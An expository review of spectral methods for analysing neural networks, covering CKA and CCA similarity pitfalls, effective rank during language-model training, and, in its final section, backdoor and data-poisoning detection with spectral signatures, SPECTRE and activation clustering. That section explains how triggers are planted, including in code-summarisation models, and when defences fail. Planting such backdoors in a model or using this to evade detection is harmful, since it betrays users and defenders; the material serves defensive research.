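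Because CKA weights the leading directions heavily, it can miss the loss of smaller ones even when that loss reduces accuracy. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this on the language model BERT by deleting the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest. It counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the difference between networks trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. PWCCA detected it after about 55% were deleted, when accuracy was still 75%.

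*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusts artificial data until they score highly against a reference dataset. Data optimised for CKA matched the reference's first principal component early, but matched a much weaker second component only at very high scores. Two datasets can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ greatly in weaker directions, which may include features the network uses.

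### Sample size and recent evaluations

Even two layers of pure noise have a CKA score above zero. With $n$ inputs and $d$ units per layer, the standard formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$ for independent Gaussian noise. The score is therefore about 0.5 if there are as many units as inputs, and 0.89 if there are eight times as many.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how this can produce a false trend. Earlier work had found that vision and language models represent the same content more similarly as they improve. But better models also tend to be wider, which raises the scores, and deeper, which gives researchers more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one model's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and recompute the final score each time. They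 then set the new zero at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the apparent trend in SVCCA disappeared. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models therefore seem to agree more with vision models on which inputs are close together, but there is much less evidence that their leading directions converge.

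Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) found in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that measuring too few units has the opposite effect, making both CCA and CKA underestimate similarity. This happens because the estimated eigenvectors spread over many of the true ones. It mainly affects comparisons with brains, where researchers can record only some of the neurons.

No measure works best everywhere. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. SVCCA did not stand out in any of the three. One test was whether a measure could separate groups of networks that relied to different degrees on an artificial hint in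 the training data. On ResNet-18 image networks, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 and SVCCA scored 0.55, but on BERT they scored only 0.38 and 0.36.

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) repeated the ReSi tests that compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' accuracy or predictions. Across the settings it reports, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.52 for CKA and from −0.33 to 0.11 for PWCCA. Researchers still use SVCCA alongside other measures. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares models trained to forget part of their data with models retrained without that data. The two looked more alike under SVCCA than under CKA, so the choice of measure affects how successful the forgetting appears.

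### One direction that many networks share

A simpler approach is to compare only the leading vector. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, took the top left singular vector of the activations just before the output, or of the narrowest layer in autoencoders. They compared networks of several designs trained on the same images, some with labels and some without. Most pairs of vectors were about 10° apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.985. Early in training, the vectors were 70° to 80° away from those of fully trained networks.

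In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the first vector carried 56.7% of the variation, the second to tenth each carried between 3% and about 8%, and the eleventh carried only 0.1%. This suggests that the features occupy about ten directions, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. Vectors two to six showed no consistent agreement between networks, but the networks could still share the whole ten-dimensional space. Individual vectors can differ even within a shared space when they carry such similar amounts of variation. Kornblith and colleagues found a shared space of about ten dimensions in the layer before the output of their own CIFAR-10 networks.

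The agreement on the top vector may also be less informative than it seems. Liu and colleagues don't mention centring the activations, so the leading vector may mostly reflect their average. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the leading vector of uncentred ReLU activations gives every image an entry of the same sign. Two such vectors overlap heavily even if they are otherwise unrelated. If their entries vary by 12% around the average, the angle between them is only about 10°. Liu and colleagues checked that the entries are not identical, but this doesn't rule out a large contribution from the average. Repeating the comparison with centred activations would show whether the agreement depends on it.

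The trained networks' top vectors were much less closely aligned with that of the raw images, at angles of 50° to 60° (an overlap of 0.5 to 0.64). In most comparisons, networks with smaller angles had higher accuracy. However, the angle scored 3.3 on a competition's scale for predicting how well networks handle new images, while accuracy on randomly altered training images scored 13.5.

Even with centring, agreement on one dominant vector would show only that the networks rank the inputs similarly along their largest pattern. They could still use that pattern for different purposes, or differ in the weaker patterns that distinguish most classes.

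### Similarity maps driven by a few images

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network and plotted the scores as a map. The maps of wide or deep ResNets had a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. Smaller networks had no such square unless they were trained on less data.

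The block arises from the first principal component of its layers' activations, which accounted for most of the variance. When one component dominates in this way, CKA is almost equal to the squared overlap between the first components of the two layers, and inside the block that component passed nearly unchanged from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the activations, the block almost vanished. Yet networks trained from different random starts had very different first components inside their blocks, although their other layers were fairly similar.

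Two years later, the same researchers traced the cause to a small number of images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They measured how far each test image lies along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. A few such images can dominate the variance. If 1% of images have activations 100 times as long as the rest, all in the same direction, that direction accounts for about 99% of the variance. In one network the dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained the same way from a different random initialization, they had white backgrounds.

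Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images erased the block in all three networks that Nguyen and colleagues examined. In one, leaving out just 1% was enough, which is about 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Only the images used to compare the layers had changed, not the networks. A striking similarity map can therefore reflect a handful of inputs and reveal little about how the layers treat the others.

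The component reflects something real in the images. Nguyen and colleagues made plain-coloured images by copying one corner pixel across the whole image. Plain blue images strongly activated the network whose dominant images were blue, while plain white ones did not, and the other network showed the opposite pattern. The networks don't seem to need this direction to classify images, since adding a training penalty whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance removed the block without reducing accuracy.

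The map can also hide changes during training. In one network, the block looked almost the same after epoch 20 of 300, but the images responsible for it kept changing for much longer.

Some layers in the blocks were redundant. In the 2020 study, simple classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improved inside the block, and deleting layers from the middle of the network had little effect on its accuracy. These tests are much better evidence of redundancy than the map because they measure performance on all the test images.

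Nguyen and colleagues studied networks that were large for their small image datasets, and they caution that language models trained on far more varied data need separate study. One direction can also dominate a language model's activations, but in Qwen3-0.6B the cause is a few units with enormous values. Recomputing a similarity map without the most extreme inputs, and again without the first component, takes little compute and shows whether either is responsible for the map's pattern.

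## Observation: the spectrum of activations during language-model training

Researchers have also followed individual language models through training. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Anyone can feed the same texts to each checkpoint and compute the spectrum of its activations. Most of this work reduces the spectrum to one or two numbers, which makes long training runs easy to compare. These numbers can show how many directions account for the variation, but not what any direction represents, because they leave out the singular vectors.

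### RankMe and alpha-ReQ

The two numbers most commonly used to summarize the spectrum come from research on image networks trained without labels. The training loss of such a network is a poor guide to whether it has learned anything useful. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed checking the effective rank of its activations instead, using the version based on singular values. They trained 110 networks with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally classified images better. A high rank was necessary for good accuracy but didn't guarantee it, and they advise against using it to compare different training methods.

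Alpha-ReQ measures how quickly the spectrum falls off. It assumes that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

and estimates $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found such spectra in the middle layers of three kinds of image network.

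In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) took the idea partly from neuroscience, where recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques have an $\alpha$ close to 1. They argue that a large $\alpha$ leaves the weakest directions with so little variance that a classifier takes very long to learn from them, while a small $\alpha$ raises their upper bound on the classifier's error on new inputs. In nine image networks, the layers with $\alpha$ near 1 gave the best accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. Garrido and colleagues object that the power law breaks down when activations have collapsed onto a few directions, which is when a warning would be most useful.

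The name "RankMe" does not always refer to the same formula. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the original definition, but some work on language models uses the name for the eigenvalue version. The gap is large even for a smooth spectrum. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions and an exact power law, the two formulas give:

| $\alpha$ | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values |
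|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 787 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 180 |

A RankMe of 180 could therefore describe either of these two very different spectra.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activation for the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They used the eigenvalue version of RankMe.

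The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first collapsed while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was still ramping up, and the models repeated phrases largely regardless of context. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that followed, variance concentrated in the leading directions again, so RankMe fell and $\alpha$ rose. The same pattern appeared in middle layers and with other texts. The largest OLMo model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

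#### Memorised phrases and answers to questions

Li and colleagues compared the models with a simple predictor based on phrase counts, to connect the phases with what the models had learned. The predictor finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these endings were at most five tokens long. A language model that agrees with this predictor therefore behaves as if it relied on short memorised phrases.

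In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, agreement with the predictor rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA then rose, mostly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the compression. The second claim has less support, because TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge. The late rise in TriviaQA scores could mean that the models had stored more facts, whether or not they used context better.

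Li and colleagues also report that SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank in six models, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89, though they describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. During the expansion, accuracy and effective rank rose together, so a lower rank can't be what makes a model answer correctly.

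### Why the rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a toy model, a linear network with two layers of weights and the standard loss for predicting tokens. Let $F$ be the matrix of hidden activations (examples × dimensions), $W$ the output weights, $Y$ the correct tokens and $P$ the predicted probabilities. If the two layers start out balanced, $F$ and $W$ have the same singular values $\sigma_i$, and with learning rate $\eta$ these follow

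$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\,\sigma_i\; u_i^\top (Y-P)\,v_i$$

Here $u_i$ gives the examples that show pattern $i$, and $v_i$ gives the tokens that go with it. The last part of the formula measures how much of the network's remaining error lies along the pattern. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, each pattern grows in proportion to its current strength and to what the network has not yet learned about it.

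At first most of the error comes from common tokens, so the network learns to separate them. The main directions then all grow as the network's predictions for common tokens become more confident, and the effective rank rises. The network learns rare tokens last, and if the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, it can't give each one a separate direction and must reuse existing ones. The strongest direction then grows fastest, so its share of the variance increases and the effective rank falls.

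The effective rank can fall even while every eigenvalue is growing. For example, if two eigenvalues go from 2 and 2 to 6 and 3, the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.89. A lower effective rank is therefore not evidence that a model has discarded information.

The compression disappeared from the toy model when Li and colleagues made all tokens equally common or gave the hidden layer enough dimensions. When they replaced the standard loss with squared error, the effective rank rose and quickly levelled off. Real language models meet all three conditions for compression: some words are far more common than others, vocabularies are much larger than hidden layers, and training uses the standard loss. But the toy model assumes that learning from one example never changes the prediction for another, which is untrue of language models. The controls also do not show whether compression would disappear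 in a real model if its training text had equally common tokens. Testing this would require retraining a model on altered text.

### Opposite effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training a model on large amounts of text, developers train it further to make it useful. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of this further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that people preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer, such as the solution to a mathematical problem, is correct.

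The effective rank rose throughout the first two stages and fell throughout the third. As it fell, the model's answers became less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but the predecessor did better with 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but less likely to use rarer approaches that occasionally worked.

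Li and colleagues suggest that, in fine-tuning, a higher effective rank goes with the model memorising the examples and becoming less robust. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on a set of conversations. Checkpoints with more pre-training had a higher effective rank before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they did better on held-out conversations from the same set, but not on conversations from another source, where their loss levelled off or got slightly worse. These checkpoints also differed from the earlier ones in what else they had learned, so the experiment can't show that the rank caused the loss of robustness. The Tülu result has a similar limitation, because the three stages used different data and ran in a fixed order.

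### Removing the dominant directions

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models need their leading principal components. They removed the top 10 or 50 components from the activations, or kept only those, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
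|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

The directions in which activations vary most are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for answering these questions. Researchers who examine only the first few components of a language model's activations may be studying the ones that matter least for such a task.

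The half of the test that keeps only the ten leading directions is less informative than the other, because any ten directions might do badly on their own in a layer with thousands of dimensions. A comparison with ten random directions would show whether the leading ones are unusually poor. The score of 0.155 is also well below chance, which suggests that the damaged model favours wrong answers for some reason unrelated to science.

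The removal result is more surprising, but it comes from a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to rank four options. Removing a direction that raises or lowers all four scores equally would not change the ranking. A leading direction that tracked how common a token is, for instance, might matter more when the model writes freely.

Raghu and colleagues' image classifiers needed only about 25 directions to distinguish ten classes. A language model is likely to need many more, because it predicts which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next.

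Li and colleagues take the test as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. The test does support looking beyond the top components, but it also shows a weakness in the eigenvalue version of effective rank, which depends heavily on those components. In the power-law example with $\alpha=1$, the top ten directions account for 39% of the variance, and removing them would raise the effective rank from 180 to 467. If a language model's spectrum looked like this, removing those directions could more than double its effective rank with almost no effect on its SciQ score.

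### Poor models with a high rank

If effective rank reflected quality, it should help identify the better of two finished models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of text and settings such as the learning rate. They mainly measured the output weight matrix, whose rows are the tokens' output vectors, rather than the activations. They used the singular-value version of effective rank and expressed it as a percentage of the largest possible rank.

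The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Training settings explained much of the variation:

- Larger batches (more examples per training step) raised the rank, while the loss first improved and then got worse.
- Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, also raised the rank. The smallest models did best with weak decay, and larger ones with somewhat more.
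- Ending training with a higher learning rate raised the rank and made the loss worse.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that a low rank causes small models to deteriorate late in training. Pythia-14M does deteriorate, and the rank of its output matrix drops sharply at the same time. They trained a model with the same configuration except for one change to how its layers are connected, and it showed neither the deterioration nor the sharp drop in rank. Another version, trained on less text with small batches, reached a much lower rank without deteriorating, so a low rank alone doesn't cause deterioration.

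The researchers also found another practical use for the measure. The smallest models with extremely low rank performed much worse when their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory, even if they had performed well before.

Kulkarni and colleagues mostly compared the weights of finished models, whereas Li and colleagues followed activations within a training run, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But Kulkarni and colleagues also analyzed last-token activations in a supplement, and found that a higher activation rank went with a higher loss across the 108 models, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.73 when they adjusted for model size and amount of text using a standard scaling law, but it fell to −0.12 when they also controlled for the training settings. Adding the activation rank to a prediction based on size, compute and amount of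 text explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

These models are all smaller than the ones Li and colleagues studied, so the relationship could differ at larger scales. Until someone runs a similar comparison at those scales, it isn't safe to rank language models by effective rank unless they were trained with the same settings.

### Later studies of the phases

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the expansion and compression in a model with 254 million parameters. They trained it first on formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of web text. During the compression, it reached a lower effective rank than three comparison models, one with no preliminary training and two that had started with other artificial data. It also had the highest average accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the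 model without preliminary training. Setting 40% of the weights to zero reduced its accuracy by 14.4%, and that of the model without preliminary training by 24.7%.

This fits the idea that compression is useful, but there was only one full training run for each of the four models. Training on logic could also have produced the low rank and the higher accuracy separately. The logic model's advantage did not extend to predicting web text, where it did no better than a model first trained on sequences of nested brackets.

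Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. When the model started from random weights, the effective rank of its activations fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. A version pretrained on language started at about 50 and declined to 27. Roger and colleagues suggest that the pretrained version skipped the initial collapse because its activations were already organised.

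The resemblance to Li and colleagues' phases may be superficial. The forecasting model uses a different loss, and with 1,024 dimensions for 1,024 possible values, it lacks the bottleneck that the toy model needs for compression. Averages can also hide differences between layers. In the version that had learned language, the rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

The phases may not be universal in language models either. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how much information models keep about their input, without using a spectrum. By this measure, larger models also expanded and then compressed, but a model with 1 billion parameters behaved very differently. Li and colleagues saw their phases in models well below that size, so the two measures probably don't track the same process.

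### What a single number can diagnose

The most direct test of effective rank as a warning sign comes from Wang, who deliberately made training go wrong in different ways. When the training data contained too many duplicates, every version of the effective rank rose while the loss on new text got much worse. When the learning rate was badly chosen, the versions computed from centred activations fell, while uncentred RankMe moved in different directions in different runs. Together with the earlier results, this covers every combination of rising or falling rank with better or worse performance:

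| Situation | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion during pre-training (Li and colleagues) | rises | improves |
| Compression during pre-training (Li and colleagues) | falls | improves |
| Too much duplicated data (Wang) | rises | worsens on new text |
| Training a language model on time series (Roger and colleagues) | falls on text, from 165 to 25 | worsens on text |

Neither a rise nor a fall in effective rank is therefore a sign of healthy training in itself. A change can be interpreted only by comparing it with a normal run of the same model, at the same point in training and with the same formula. Kulkarni and colleagues report Li and colleagues' result backwards, linking low rank to memorisation and high rank to the use of long contexts.

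Comparing effective rank with that of a normal run can help identify what went wrong. Wang's detector, which flagged both increases and decreases, caught every kind of failure, and the direction of the change distinguished one kind from another. But it didn't consistently flag failures before they showed up in the loss on held-out text, and it raised false alarms. Developers of language models can measure that loss at any time with little compute, so effective rank is less valuable to them than to the image researchers who first adopted it, who could learn little from their training loss.

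## Finding tampered training data, where the answer is known

In most trained networks, nobody knows in advance which directions should matter, so it is hard to judge whether a singular vector corresponds to anything real. Backdoors are an exception. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training examples and giving them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs the chosen label when the trigger is present. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a street-sign classifier whose training data included stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. The classifier learned to classify any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit.

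When researchers plant a backdoor themselves, they know which examples they altered, so they can count how many of those a method based on singular vectors finds and how many clean examples it flags by mistake.

### Scoring examples along one direction

The method of Tran and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label, record their activations $a_i$ at a late layer, and subtract the average $\bar a$.
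3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix.
4. Give each example the score $\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared projection onto that vector.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned (altered) examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from each class. If the limit is 500, it discards 750 images per class, most of them clean. This hardly affected accuracy in Tran and colleagues' experiments, where it stayed between 92% and 93% on ordinary images.

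### How large the shift must be

Suppose that clean activations have a variance of 1 along some line, and that a fraction $e$ of the class is poisoned and shifted along the line by $D$ standard deviations. The class average moves by $eD$. Clean examples then lie $eD$ from the average on one side, and poisoned ones $(1-e)D$ on the other. The variance increases by

$$(1-e)(eD)^2 + e\big((1-e)D\big)^2 = e(1-e)D^2$$

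If 5% of the examples shift by six standard deviations, the variance along the line rises from 1 to about 2.7. If they shift by only two, it rises to about 1.2, which is too little to stand out from the noise baseline in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples. In such a layer, a pattern must add about 0.9 to the variance before the top singular vector begins to align with it.

A small shift also makes the scores less useful, even if the vector is exactly right. With a shift of six, clean examples score about 1.1 on average and poisoned ones about 33, but with a shift of two, the averages are 1.0 and 4.6. If the activations follow a bell curve, clean examples with the smaller shift outnumber poisoned ones by more than two to one among scores above 3.6.

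Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. If no direction has a variance above $\sigma^2$ within either group, and $e$ is below one half, it is enough that the group averages $\mu$ satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

There is then a cut-off such that fewer than a fraction $e$ of the clean examples fall above it and fewer than a fraction $e$ of the poisoned ones fall below it. For this guarantee, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24 if 1% are. Smaller shifts can also work, because Tran and colleagues did not try to find the lowest possible constant. But $\sigma$ is measured along the direction in which the activations vary most, so a class that varies a lot in any direction needs a larger shift.

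### Results on images

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added a coloured pixel or a small shape to images of one class and labelled them as another. These are five of the eight attacks with 250 poisoned images in their main results:

| Attacker's label | Attack success before cleaning | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining | Same images, untampered network |
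|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird (another trigger) | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attack success is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. The other three attacks succeeded at least 98.6% of the time before cleaning, and the method found every poisoned image in them. With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven in any of these eight attacks.

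The spectrum also changed as the variance calculation predicts. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031.

The same method failed on raw pixels. Changing one pixel alters three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a tiny change compared with the differences between photographs. But a poisoned car looks nothing like a cat, so the trigger is by far the best evidence for the label "cat". Training strengthens whatever helps the network classify, so the trigger has a large effect on the activation by the later layers. The table supports this explanation, because the method missed fewer poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor better.

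The activations of a class might also split along natural differences, which could hide the backdoor. Tran and colleagues tested for this by merging cats and dogs into one pet class. The method still found every poisoned car labelled as a pet.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between pixels and activations with a different method, activation clustering. They reduced the last hidden layer's activations for each class to ten dimensions and split the examples into two groups. On MNIST digits with 10% poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for raw pixels. They reduced the dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, because it worked better than principal components. Principal components were therefore not the best directions even when the poisoned examples formed an obvious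 group.

### When the backdoor is not the leading direction

The top singular vector points to the backdoor only if nothing else in the class varies more. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this condition often fails. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the direction that separates the poisoned examples. If poisoning shifts 5% of the examples by six standard deviations along the second direction, the variance there rises to only 2.7. The top singular vector still follows the first direction, so the scores don't help identify the poisoned examples.

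Whitening can solve this problem by rescaling the directions so that clean activations have a variance of 1 in each, which makes the backdoor's variance of 2.7 the largest. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone. The covariance of the whole class includes the backdoor's variance, so whitening with it would reduce that variance to 1 as well and hide the backdoor. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates their covariance with robust statistics, methods whose estimates hardly change when a small share of the data is corrupt. It then scores examples by combining their projections onto several directions, with more weight on the leading ones.

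Hayase and colleagues compared the two methods on trucks that carried a single altered pixel and the label "deer":

| Poisoned images | Attack success with no defence | After Tran and colleagues' method | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the simpler method made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Replacing the robust estimate with the ordinary covariance reduced the number of poisoned images found from 124 of 125 to 51. The simpler method's failure with 250 images is surprising, since it caught nearly all the poisoned images in several of Tran and colleagues' attacks that succeeded about as often as this one. The outcome probably depends on the trigger and the training run as well as the number of poisoned images.

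The drop can be abrupt. In another attack, which used poisoned images whose labels looked correct, the simpler method found all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only 1 when there were 125. We would expect a sudden failure like this if the backdoor's direction had fallen behind another one in the ranking.

SPECTRE's robust estimate needs far more examples than dimensions, so the method first reduces the activations to their leading directions. Choosing how many to keep is difficult because the right number varies between attacks. SPECTRE worked well only with about 55 directions or fewer in one attack, but needed at least 85 in another, which had 31 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues choose the number automatically by looking for the one that makes the suspicious examples stand out most.

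#### Choosing singular vectors for code models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examined the same choice in models that summarise computer code. The backdoor made them describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. The study tested 28 configurations of the defence against nine attacks (three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates). For six of the nine attacks, another configuration worked better than the one used in earlier work, which had ten singular vectors.

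With 1% of the data poisoned, attack success after cleaning averaged 10.8% when the defence used ten or more singular vectors, and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. This is probably because shifting 1% of the examples by six standard deviations adds only about 0.36 to the variance, so the backdoor's direction should rank lower. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the study recommends fewer vectors, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, attack success averaged 76% with few vectors and 82% with many. At 10%, the averages were 90% and 92%, and the confidence intervals overlapped at both rates.

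Before cleaning, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at 1% poisoning. A defence that removes 90% of the poisoned examples from a dataset with 10% poisoning might therefore have no effect, because the remaining 1% could be enough for the attack to succeed. Across configurations, how well the defence worked correlated more strongly with the share of clean examples in the remaining data (0.76) than with the share of poisoned examples removed (0.31).

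The best configuration reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 4.3%, but the researchers identified that configuration by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose the configuration this way.

### Too many poisoned examples

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both 2018 methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The results use AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Tamang ranked the images within each class before combining the classes, which limits the AUROC because every clean class also has top-ranked images. The table includes the highest AUROC that perfect separation could produce, calculated from the class sizes.

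| Dataset | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Highest possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.778 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the singular-vector score separated tampered images from clean ones almost perfectly at every rate, and the apparent decline comes from the ranking. The score really did fail in the last row, even though the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time.

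Tamang leaves this failure unexplained, but the formula for the score suggests a cause. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as the target class already had, so half the class is now poisoned. The average then lies midway between the two groups, so both are the same distance from it and receive similar squared scores. The singular vector may still be right, because $e(1-e)D^2$ is largest when $e$ is one half. Plotting the projections without squaring them would test this explanation. If it is correct, they should form two separate clumps.

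Activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays at every poisoning rate, and 92% and 96% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images at the two lower rates. It found none of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images at the highest rate because Tamang's version ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class.

Pandey and Ye (2025) report in *Quantization Blindspots* that none of five defences detected a backdoor in networks whose weights were stored as 8-bit numbers, although the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. Their spectral test had already failed on the uncompressed networks, so the study doesn't show that compression disabled it. The test also differed from Tran and colleagues' method, and judged a whole model by comparing the largest eigenvalue with the sum of the others. The study's protocol ran the defences on clean data. Without poisoned examples, $e$ is zero and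 the backdoor adds no variance.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the projection onto the top singular vector as a first filter in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey image backdoors in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* and conclude that spectral and clustering filters work against many attacks that use a visible patch and false labels. However, these filters are not guaranteed to separate tampered examples from clean ones when an attacker anticipates the test.

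### A subgroup, but not a mechanism

If retraining without the flagged examples removes the backdoor, that confirms those examples caused it, but it doesn't show what the singular vector represents. Tran and colleagues attribute the separation to the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned digits had activations close to those of clean digits from their original class, which suggests another cause. A direction that separates poisoned trucks from deer might reflect the trigger, the trucks themselves, or both.

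Chen and colleagues identified the subgroups by looking at the examples. The average image of one group showed stop signs with a sticky note. In a set of film reviews, the most typical words of the suspicious group included the attacker's signature, "travelerthehorse", along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in reviews labelled negative.

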